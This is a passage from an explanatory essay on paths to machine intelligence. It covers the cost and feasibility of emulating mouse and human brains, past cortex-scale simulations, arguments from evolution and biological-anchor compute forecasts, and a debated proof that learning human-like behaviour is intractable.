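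Leaving plasticity out of the minimum makes sense for a model of a reflex, but not for machine intelligence, because a system whose connections never change can't learn anything that lasts. Neuromodulation also matters, because a hungry fly and a full one respond differently to the same drop of sugar, while the fly model has only one response.

To add either, modellers need further measurements from living animals. Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expect to take thousands of hours of experiments. For the fly, Pospisil and colleagues suggested using the connectome to decide which pairs of neurons to test. The fly's roughly 140,000 neurons form some 20 billion possible pairs, but only 0.01% of these, about 2 million, share a synapse. This method relies on neurons having little direct effect on each other when they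 don't share a synapse, but Randi and colleagues found that some such pairs in the worm do affect each other directly.

The Carboncopies Foundation would judge an emulation by whether its internal activity matches the animal's, even when the animal is doing nothing. For example, a fly has a ring of neurons that tracks which way it is facing, and an emulation should have one too. Randi's atlas already allows a demanding test for the worm. Modellers could fix every value in advance, without fitting any to the atlas, then stimulate each simulated neuron in turn and compare the responses with those recorded in normal worms and in mutants with impaired neuropeptide release. A model that predicted both sets of responses would show that its builders had found the right parts and rules.

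For machine intelligence, the most useful success would be a model that learns as the animal does. Male flies court less after females have rejected them. If builders scanned a male fly that had never met a female, added rules measured in other flies and ran the result, the copy should court vigorously at first and less after repeated rejection, without anyone programming or training it to do so. No worm or fly model has yet passed a test of this kind.

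## What it would take to emulate a mouse or a human brain

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fruit fly, and a human has about 86 billion, roughly 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of either brain. To emulate one, researchers would have to preserve and slice the brain, image the slices, trace each neuron through the images, correct the tracing, work out how every neuron and synapse behaves, and then run and test the model. Enough money and machines might make most of these steps possible. Working out how the neurons and synapses behave is harder, because no existing method can take the necessary measurements across a whole mammalian brain.

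### From a brain to a wiring diagram

Preserving the brain is routine in laboratory animals. Technicians pump chemicals through it to fix its structure in place, then remove the brain. Fixed tissue lasts long enough for a laboratory to spend years imaging it. Stains soak in slowly, which is one reason to cut even small brains into pieces before staining them.

Laboratories can reliably cut slabs about 1 millimetre thick, though Zanichelli and colleagues note that this gets harder as brains get bigger. For many kinds of electron microscopy, the slabs then have to become sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. A human brain is about 140 millimetres wide, so cutting it from side to side at the finer setting would produce

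140 mm ÷ 30 nm ≈ 4.7 million layers of sections.

Losing even a few slices of brain tissue matters because axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, can be as thin as 50 nanometres. Software that loses track of an axon at a gap may follow a neighbouring one on the other side.

Imaging is slow but predictable. To see synapses, microscopists need voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 nanometres across. A cubic millimetre holds 10¹⁵ of them, so a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres holds 5 × 10¹⁷. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, manage up to 200 million voxels a second. Twenty of them would need

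5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (20 × 2 × 10⁸) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain would take 30,000 microscopes running for a decade. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, the microscopes alone would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion.

Expansion microscopy could be cheaper. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water until the synapses are large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope. They can also label particular proteins, most of which electron microscopes miss. In one demonstration, a team expanded mouse cortex 16-fold and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a mouse brain, but the team used standard equipment, and faster optics should greatly reduce the time.

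Software then aligns the images and follows each neuron through them. The best alignment methods leave errors in about 0.06% of pairs of neighbouring images. A 1-millimetre axon crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart, so it would meet about 30 such errors, any of which might break the trace. Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle. Max Schons, a physician who led the work on Zanichelli and colleagues' report, writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025) that processing a mouse brain scan on 1,000 graphics processors would have taken 226 years in 2022 and would now take one or two.

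Proofreading takes by far the most labour. The software sometimes splits one neuron into two or merges two into one, and people have to find the mistakes. They need 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron, but 40 hours or more for a complex mouse neuron. The best-mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, and by January 2025 proofreaders had corrected about 1,700 of its axons. A similar piece of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, and the original release of the data included 104 proofread neurons.

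AI-driven tracing is rapidly reducing this work. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, is trying to make the tracing itself easier. Its method uses viruses to give each neuron a random combination of 18 proteins, a barcode that software can recognise on both sides of a gap. Since each protein is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible barcodes. In a whole mouse brain, about 270 neurons would share each one, and software would have to tell them apart by position. A bigger difficulty is getting the viruses into every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a virus, injected into the bloodstream, that reaches only 5 to 20% of cells.

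### What the wiring diagram would cost

The cost of $100 per neuron, from recent work on larval zebrafish, gives a first estimate:

70 million × $100 = $7 billion for a mouse

86 billion × $100 = $8.6 trillion for a human

Fish larvae are a poor guide to how much work each mammalian neuron takes to map. A larva's brain has about 100,000 neurons in at most 0.08 cubic millimetres, or at most 800 cubic micrometres per neuron. A mouse brain has about 7,000 cubic micrometres per neuron and a human brain about 14,000, so there is at least nine times as much tissue to image per neuron in a mouse and 17 times as much in a human. Mammalian neurons also have more complicated branches, which take longer to check. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents.

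That figure may be too high for an average neuron, since estimates usually assume the hardest cases, such as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. About 52 million of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small, simple cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a pyramidal cell takes 40 hours of direct labour, or $400 at $10 an hour. At that rate, direct labour for the neocortex's 8.6 million neurons would cost $3.4 billion.

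*Scaling connectomics* (2023), a report by the British research charity Wellcome, gives the most detailed cost estimate for a whole mouse brain. E11 Bio's adaptation of the figures puts imaging at $300 million, aligning and tracing at $800 million, and proofreading at $7 billion to $21 billion, for a total of $8 billion to $22 billion, or $116 to $316 per neuron. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives Wellcome's total as $10 billion over about 15 years. The simple $100 estimate is close to the low end of the per-neuron range, but for the wrong reason, because almost all of Wellcome's cost is labour that software may soon replace.

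| Assumption | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per neuron, as in larval zebrafish | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1,000 per neuron, for proofreading alone | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| Wellcome's estimate | $8–22 billion | None |
| Schons's estimate if software does nearly all the proofreading | Low hundreds of millions | About $100 billion |
| Schons's target prices: $10 per mouse neuron, $0.01 per human neuron | $700 million | $860 million |

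As the last row shows, a human connectome would cost about as much as a large scientific project if the price per neuron fell to one cent. The price fell 165-fold between the first worm map and the recent zebrafish work, and it would have to fall another 10,000-fold to reach that level.

Storing the images is expensive but possible. At 2 bytes per voxel, the mouse's 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels take up 1 exabyte (10¹⁸ bytes). A human brain of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres would take up 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes, at least an eighth of the estimated 16,000 exabytes of storage in the world in 2025. But compression methods can already shrink such images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace. That would reduce the human total to about 16 to 22 exabytes, which Zanichelli and colleagues think large data centres could handle.

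### Setting the parameters

The most direct way to learn how neurons behave is to record them in the living animal before preserving its brain. In mice, researchers have recorded about a million neurons at once, twice a second. Schons assumes that full coverage would mean measuring every neuron 200 times a second:

Needed: 70 million × 200 = 14 billion measurements per second

Achieved: 1 million × 2 = 2 million measurements per second

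That is a 7,000-fold shortfall, and faster cameras alone would not close it, because brain tissue scatters light and microscopes cannot resolve individual neurons below a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. In people, surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once with a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible.

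Even perfect recordings might not be enough. Suppose neurons A and B both send signals to neuron C, whose total input is

w_A·s_A + w_B·s_B

where s is 1 when a neuron fires and w is the strength of its connection. If A and B always fire together and C then receives 8 units, the strengths could be 3 and 5, or 7 and 1. The recordings can't distinguish these, but the two versions of C will behave differently as soon as A fires alone. To find the right values, an experimenter has to stimulate A without B. Researchers can do this with light for chosen neurons in a mouse. In living people, no method can stimulate neurons one at a time across the brain.

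An emulation also needs a value for each parameter in its neuron models. Schons allows up to 10,000 parameters per neuron for a fairly simple model, which comes to as many as 700 billion for a mouse brain and 860 trillion for a human brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore think that builders will have to infer the behaviour of most mammalian neurons from their structure. Some evidence suggests this can work. One team measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same tissue under an electron microscope and found that synapse size reliably predicted strength. Similar rules might relate the proteins in a neuron's membrane to how readily it fires. Researchers could learn such rules in worms, fish and flies, where they can measure both structure and activity, then apply them to a scan of a mouse.

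So far this is mostly a research programme. A rule that holds in a fish may fail in a mouse, and researchers can't use synapse size to learn about the chemicals that drift between cells. Chemists have found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides, but researchers have tested sensors for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides combined.

### Running and testing the model

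The computing power that an emulation needs depends on the level at which the brain's scales separate, which nobody knows. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the demands of running a human brain in real time at each level:

| Level of detail | Items to track | Memory (bytes) | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 10²² |
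| Concentrations of small molecules | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁵ |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁶ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10²⁷ |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10²¹ | 10²¹ | 10³⁰ |
| Individual molecules | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10⁴³ |

FLOP/s is the number of arithmetic operations per second. The second row assumes 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing 1,000 operations per time step, with 10,000 time steps per second, for a total of 10²² FLOP/s. El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, reaches 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It could supply the arithmetic for the first row, but the second would take nearly 6,000 such machines, and the last is beyond any foreseeable computer.

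The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates how much computing power a machine would need to do the brain's tasks equally well, even if it worked quite differently inside. His central range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and he thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. The 10¹⁵ figure is a thousandth of what Sandberg and Bostrom allow for spiking neurons. A copy has to reproduce the brain's operations whether or not they contribute to the task, so people who copy a brain because they do not understand it may need far more computing power than people who find a better program.

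Zanichelli and colleagues put a simple model of a mouse neuron at 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At the same rates, a human brain would need

86 billion × 0.3 to 4 million ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

86 billion × 15 to 30 kilobytes ≈ 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes.

Schons's more recent figure for a human brain is about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, at least 30 times higher, so none of these numbers is precise. They also leave out plasticity. But even 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is within the theoretical capacity of the largest AI data centres.

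Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic. One recent graphics processor can do the arithmetic for a whole mouse brain, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory and the model needs 1 to 2 terabytes. Builders would have to split a mouse brain model across four to eight such chips and a human one across 4,500 to 9,000. A spike on one chip may then have to reach thousands of neurons on others, and a typical simulator updates every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for messages.

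This problem has been getting worse because arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over a decade, that makes arithmetic 243 times faster, memory 10 times faster and links 5 times faster. Programmers can partly avoid the problem by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. A synapse that receives four spikes a second then needs four updates a second instead of 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to reduce computing needs by a few orders of magnitude, although the savings are smaller when a network is dense and very active.

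Testing is the least developed stage. In the most advanced benchmark, ZAPBench, a model receives 10 seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and has to predict the next 30 seconds. Nobody can record enough of a mouse's brain to run the same test. An alternative is to check only whether a virtual animal behaves like a real one.

### Simulations the size of a cortex

Several teams have run models with as many neurons as a mammal's cortex. In 2009 IBM researchers announced one larger than a cat's cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses. It filled the 144 terabytes of memory on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. Some of its wiring statistics came from measurements of cat visual cortex, but the neurons were simple spiking units and nobody had scanned a cat's brain to build it. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the rival Blue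 Brain Project in Switzerland, called the announcement a hoax.

The New Atlantis argued that "cat-scale" meant very little, because the researchers could have simplified the model neurons further, simulated more of them and called the result "human-scale". This is a fair criticism of the label. The run showed that a computer could simulate a network of that size, but not that the network did anything a cat's brain does.

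Markram's own approach included far more biological detail. In 2009 he told a TED audience that a detailed artificial human brain could be built within ten years. Blue Brain's main result, published in 2015, was a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team had measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of sampled neurons and the density of each type, but not which neurons connect to which. Their software filled the space with copies of the sampled shapes, placed synapses where the branches came close together, and removed the surplus until the totals matched experiments.

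The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this makes a brain "realistically connected in the statistical sense" rather than one that follows a real wiring diagram. The difference could matter, since shuffling the connection strengths in Shiu's fly model almost always eliminated its response to sugar. The activity in Blue Brain's simulation resembled recordings from animals in several ways, but as with neurons A and B, different sets of values can produce the same activity.

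By 2024 the model had grown more than 100-fold, to 4.2 million neurons, and the team still inferred the wiring in much the same way. They also filled gaps in the rat data with measurements from mice, and gaps in the data on young animals with measurements from adults.

In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, led in part by Markram, with a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over ten years. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission that criticised the project's narrow approach and management and threatened a boycott. The project replaced its leadership in 2015 and shifted towards shared databases and computing tools. It ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. This is strong evidence against Markram's timetable but weaker evidence against copying a brain, because the project never had a scan of a whole brain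 to copy.

Researchers at Fudan University in China built the first model with as many neurons as a whole human brain. It had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,012 graphics processors at 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team estimated the density of neurons and the connections between regions from scans of one researcher's brain, then adjusted the model to match recordings of blood flow. The scans divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, each holding about 2 million neurons on average. Across the cortex, the fitted model's activity correlated with the recordings at 0.75, but a great many different networks could produce the same averages over 2 million neurons. The processors had only about 2.6 kilobytes of memory for each neuron, and the team gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number according to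 Schons.

In late 2025 a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate an entire mouse cortex. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* reports that the simulation had nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, supplied data on neuron types and the pathways between regions. Nobody has mapped the synapses of a whole mouse cortex, so the team filled in the individual connections by rule. One of the researchers reasonably called the run "a technical milestone".

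In early 2026, Futurism reported that another team had scaled up a network of spiking neurons on the German supercomputer JUPITER to 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as in the human cortex. This showed that the machine could run such a network, but the full simulation was still to come. Markus Diesmann, one of the researchers, expects large networks to do "qualitatively different things than small ones". He may be right, but to do what a human cortex does, a network would also need the right connections. The largest piece of human cortex that anyone has imaged in enough detail to show them contains about 16,000 neurons.

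Sandberg and Bostrom predicted in 2008 that computing power and funding for scanning facilities would most likely hold back large emulations. Scanning still needs money, but computing power has grown much faster than knowledge of what to compute. The speed of leading supercomputers rose about 42,000-fold between 2004 and 2024, whereas Schons estimates that the rate at which researchers can record from neurons rose about 1,000-fold in 40 years.

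Schons nevertheless thinks that emulating a fly or a larval fish, for about $100 million, could lead to a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows that costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. Before any overruns, the human budget is less than the $100 billion he expects a first human connectome to cost if it costs 1,000 times as much as a mouse's. That budget therefore depends on scanning becoming much cheaper, and also on someone finding out how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

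## Whether undirected search could find intelligence at an affordable cost

Alan Turing estimated the work needed to write a mind by hand before he proposed an alternative. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) guessed that a program able to pass for a person in a typed conversation would need about 10⁹ binary digits. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people could finish in fifty years if they never had to discard any work. That is 3,000 person-years, 1.5 times what Cyc had taken by 2023.

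He suggested writing a program for a child's mind instead, then educating it. He hoped that a newborn's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make it much easier to program than an adult's. He did not expect the first attempt to succeed. The experimenter would build a child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, then change it and try again. Turing matched the parts of this process to evolution:

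| Evolution | The experimenter's work |
|---|---|
| Hereditary material | Structure of the child machine |
| Mutation | Changes to the child machine |
| Natural selection | The experimenter's judgement |

Education is also a search, in Turing's words "for a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher". In both searches, the experimenter has to write a starting program and recognise a good pupil, but does not have to specify adult thought or know how the pupil thinks. Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine, but still able to predict some of its behaviour.

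He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter can judge a machine without waiting to see whether it survives, and can sometimes trace a weakness to its cause and choose a change to fix it. The second advantage depends on understanding the machine. An experimenter who doesn't understand it can still search, but will need more attempts.

Turing also saw a limit to teaching by reward and punishment. Each yes or no carries at most one bit of information, and picking out a letter of the alphabet takes 4.7 bits, so a pupil discovering a 1,000-letter poem this way would need about 4,700 answers. Natural selection has a similar problem, because all of an animal's genes are judged by one result, the number of descendants it leaves. Gradient descent largely avoids this problem, because one calculation gives the slope of the error for every weight in a network. The search AI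 companies use is therefore far from undirected, and the cost of repeating evolution is better treated as an upper limit on what they will have to pay than as a forecast.

### The argument from evolution

Chalmers offers evolution as evidence that intelligence is within reach:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
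3. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers thinks people should in principle be able to produce intelligence much faster than evolution did, because they have foresight and intelligence to start with and evolution had neither. He allows that someone could reject this argument by claiming that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, or an enormously complex history that nobody could reproduce.

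*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of the argument from evolution. In the first, evolution's success shows that the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. This version needs a further reason to expect engineers to succeed. In the second, engineers rerun evolution on computers, so the argument needs an estimate of the computing power required. Both versions assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, and Shulman and Bostrom argue that nobody can infer this simply from the fact that it evolved on Earth.

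### Observers always find that evolution succeeded

Our own evolution is no evidence of whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, as long as the universe is big enough for it to evolve somewhere. In either case, anyone who investigates their own origins will find that evolution produced them, because planets without intelligence have nobody to investigate. If intelligence is that rare, engineers who simulated one Earth would almost certainly get none, however fast their computers were.

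How much this objection matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom consider two answers. Under the self-sampling assumption, each person should reason as if randomly drawn from all observers of some relevant kind, and the objection stands. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. There would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers in our position if intelligence evolved easily, so the objection fails under this assumption.

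The second answer strongly supports the evolutionary argument, but it has implausible consequences. Someone who accepted it would bet that intelligence evolves easily even if the biological evidence favored the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. If they gave any chance at all to the universe containing infinitely many observers like them, they would also have to be certain that it does. It seems safer to interpret the biological evidence using the self-sampling assumption.

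Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is useful evidence here because observers can exist without it. People were bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in octopuses. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation. If it were equally likely beforehand that echolocation appears on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers, finding it on Earth would make the 100% hypothesis 100 times as likely as the 1% hypothesis.

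The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have memory, communicate visually and use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated from our line about 100 million years ago and use tools too. So evolving flexible learning from a primitive nervous system can't have required extraordinary luck, at least on a planet like this one.

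This answers the objection only in part. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so the lucky step may have been the evolution of nervous systems. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program's methods can't be. No other species has reached the human level, although this may be because humans occupied the niche first and caused the extinction of many other species.

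Timing gives some evidence about the rest. Call a step "hard" if it would typically take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If intelligence requires *n* hard steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. The more hard steps there are, the closer to the end of the habitable period the successful planets should finish. Earth seems to have finished with about a fifth of its period left. The share of successful planets that would finish at least that early is

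0.8ⁿ,

which is 21% for seven hard steps but about 2 in 10 billion for a hundred. A few hard steps are quite possible, but hundreds are not. The same model makes it very likely that at most one of them came in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

For engineers, where in evolution the luck occurred matters as much as the amount. If the improbable step was the first cell, they can skip it, because computers run on electricity and don't need cells. If it was the neuron, they can study neurons, although their models might leave out whatever made neurons special. A lucky step between crow-level and human-level intelligence would be the most worrying, and the evidence about that step is the thinnest.

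### What it would cost to repeat evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. About 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, the number in a fruit fly, have 10²⁴ neurons in total, and other animals might bring that to 10²⁵. A computer would have to simulate all of them a billion times faster than real time. Shulman and Bostrom put the requirement at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s throughout the year, depending on how detailed the model neurons are. (Their inputs seem to give a lower end of 10³⁴, which is 10²⁵ neurons times a speedup of 10⁹ times 1 FLOP/s per neuron for the crudest model.) They concluded that even a century of improvement in computing at the usual pace would not be enough.

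Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used biological quantities to estimate the training needs of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. Her evolution anchor treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode worm:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Her lifetime anchor is the computation that one brain performs between birth and the age of about 32:

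10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

The two anchors correspond roughly to the two parts of Turing's plan. The smaller is the computation needed to educate a child machine that is already as good as a human baby, and the larger is the computation needed to find that machine by natural selection. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, the education would cost $10 million and the search would cost $10²⁴, or about ten billion years of the world's economic output.

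Cotra did not think either number was the most likely requirement. Existing systems needed far more experience than people do. The language model GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, was trained on 10,000 lifetimes' worth of play. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, objects and language that a machine would have to learn. She therefore multiplied the lifetime anchor by about 1,000, to a median of 10²⁷ FLOP, and still gave it only a 5% chance of being the right guide.

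She gave the evolution anchor 10%, and another 10% to the possibility that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough. She gave most of the rest to estimates based on a neural network about the size of a brain. Their medians ranged from 10³¹ FLOP, if the network could learn from tasks lasting seconds or minutes, to 10³⁸, if it needed tasks lasting around a year.

There are good reasons to think that engineers could search for intelligence more efficiently than evolution did. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it often selects against intelligence because bigger brains need more food and take longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but could not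 say whether by 5, 10 or 25.

Neither calculation includes the computing power needed to simulate an environment for the animals. Reproducing the physics of real forests and oceans in full would take an infeasible amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature, which is plausible, but nobody has evolved a general intelligence in one. Refinements of the neuron count matter little compared with these uncertainties. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* suggests 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP as a better upper bound, a little under a fifth of Cotra's figure.

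### How the largest training runs compare

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run with a published estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Grok-3 was the first model in the institute's data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025. Figures for 2026 are only guesses. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model it says is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

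| | FLOP | Human lifetimes of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| Guess for Mythos 5 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1,300 |
| Cotra's median if the lifetime anchor is right | 10²⁷ | 1,000 |
| Cotra's brain-sized networks | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ | 10⁷ to 10¹⁴ |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Shulman and Bostrom's range, as a total for the year | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷ |

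On Cotra's figures, the animals alive at any moment in evolutionary history performed about 10²⁵ FLOP every second. All the computation that went into Grok 4 would therefore cover 50 seconds of evolution. Yet trained systems can already hold conversations and prove new theorems, which no animal managed in the first 50 seconds, or for hundreds of millions of years afterwards. Whatever else they lack, these systems show that a directed search can reach some of the products of evolution for a minute fraction of its budget. (They also had help that evolution did not, since they learned from text written by people who had already evolved.)

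The comparison is also slightly unfair to evolution because, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* points out, "training compute" normally excludes the experiments that came before the final run. In Turing's scheme those experiments correspond to evolution, because researchers use them to choose one learning system over another. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. But even if experiments used a thousand times as much computation as the final run, the evolution anchor would still be more than 10¹¹ times as large as the total for Grok 4.

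Cotra's main argument against the lifetime anchor has held up less well than her arithmetic. She reasoned that if 10²⁴ FLOP or a little more were enough, some company would already have spent the money and transformed the economy. Companies have now used about as much computation as her adjusted median. The world economy is not growing ten times faster, so this does not vindicate the anchor by her standard. But the resulting systems are much closer to general intelligence than those available in 2020, which makes a requirement anywhere near 10⁴¹ FLOP hard to believe.

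### What the anchors got wrong

Six years later, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He concluded that Cotra was roughly right about how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. Her biggest mistake was underestimating progress in algorithms. She expected it to make each FLOP about 1.3 times as effective every year, but the real figure was about 3.

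This compounds quickly. Suppose that a model would have taken 10³⁰ FLOP to train with the methods of 2020. After five years of progress at Cotra's rate, it would take

10³⁰ ÷ 1.3⁵ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP,

but at the actual rate it would take

10³⁰ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Together with the growth in hardware and spending, effective computing power rose 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that Cotra's assumptions implied.

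Cotra's estimate relied mainly on one study of programs that classify images. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved about every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

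A second weakness concerns the step from brains to machines. Cotra judged how far human designs fall short of natural ones by comparing, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment quoted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph observes that most of these comparisons have little to do with the learning algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. An estimate that hardly depends on the quality of the algorithms can't be a good guide to what they need.

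Alexander adds that the choice of anchor mattered surprisingly little. The high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours to days barely changes the result. The evolution anchor therefore had little effect on the forecast. It is more useful as a rough upper bound, and only for those who accept that evolution on Earth was not a fluke and that a suitable environment would take little computation to simulate.

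### A theorem that learning is intractable

All these estimates assume that more computing power yields more intelligence at some tolerable rate. Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that it does not, because learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows faster than any polynomial as the problem gets bigger. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

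They define a problem called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can draw examples from a distribution *D*, each consisting of a situation and something a person might appropriately do in it. The engineer has to find a program *A*, no longer than a set limit, that behaves appropriately in a new situation *s* slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of possible behaviours, B_s is the set of appropriate ones, and |B_s| / |B| is the chance of picking an appropriate one at random. The margin ε(n) can be small, but it must not shrink too fast as the size of the situation, *n*, grows. This is a very low standard for a humanlike machine, and van Rooij and colleagues chose it to make the engineer's job as easy as possible.

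Their proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast way to solve this problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that experts believe to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, either a short program fits *D* perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to tell which. A fast learner would make this easy, because one could run it, test the resulting program on fresh examples, and answer "perfect" if the program beats chance. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, a result that van Rooij and colleagues take from Shuichi Hirahara's work on learning short programs. A fast solution would therefore give a fast solution to every problem in NP, the class of problems whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists assume that no such method exists, even one that uses random choices, and if they are right, no fast learner exists either.

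*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Michael Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about *D*. The reduction requires a learner that can handle any distribution, including ones built to be difficult. Human behaviour is one particular kind of distribution, and it may have structure that makes it easier to learn. For example, planning the shortest route through a set of towns is NP-hard in general, but if the towns lie along one straight road, the planner only has to visit them in order.

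Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour includes the hard cases. They would also have to account for the biases of real learning systems, which favour some patterns over others and might favour the right ones.

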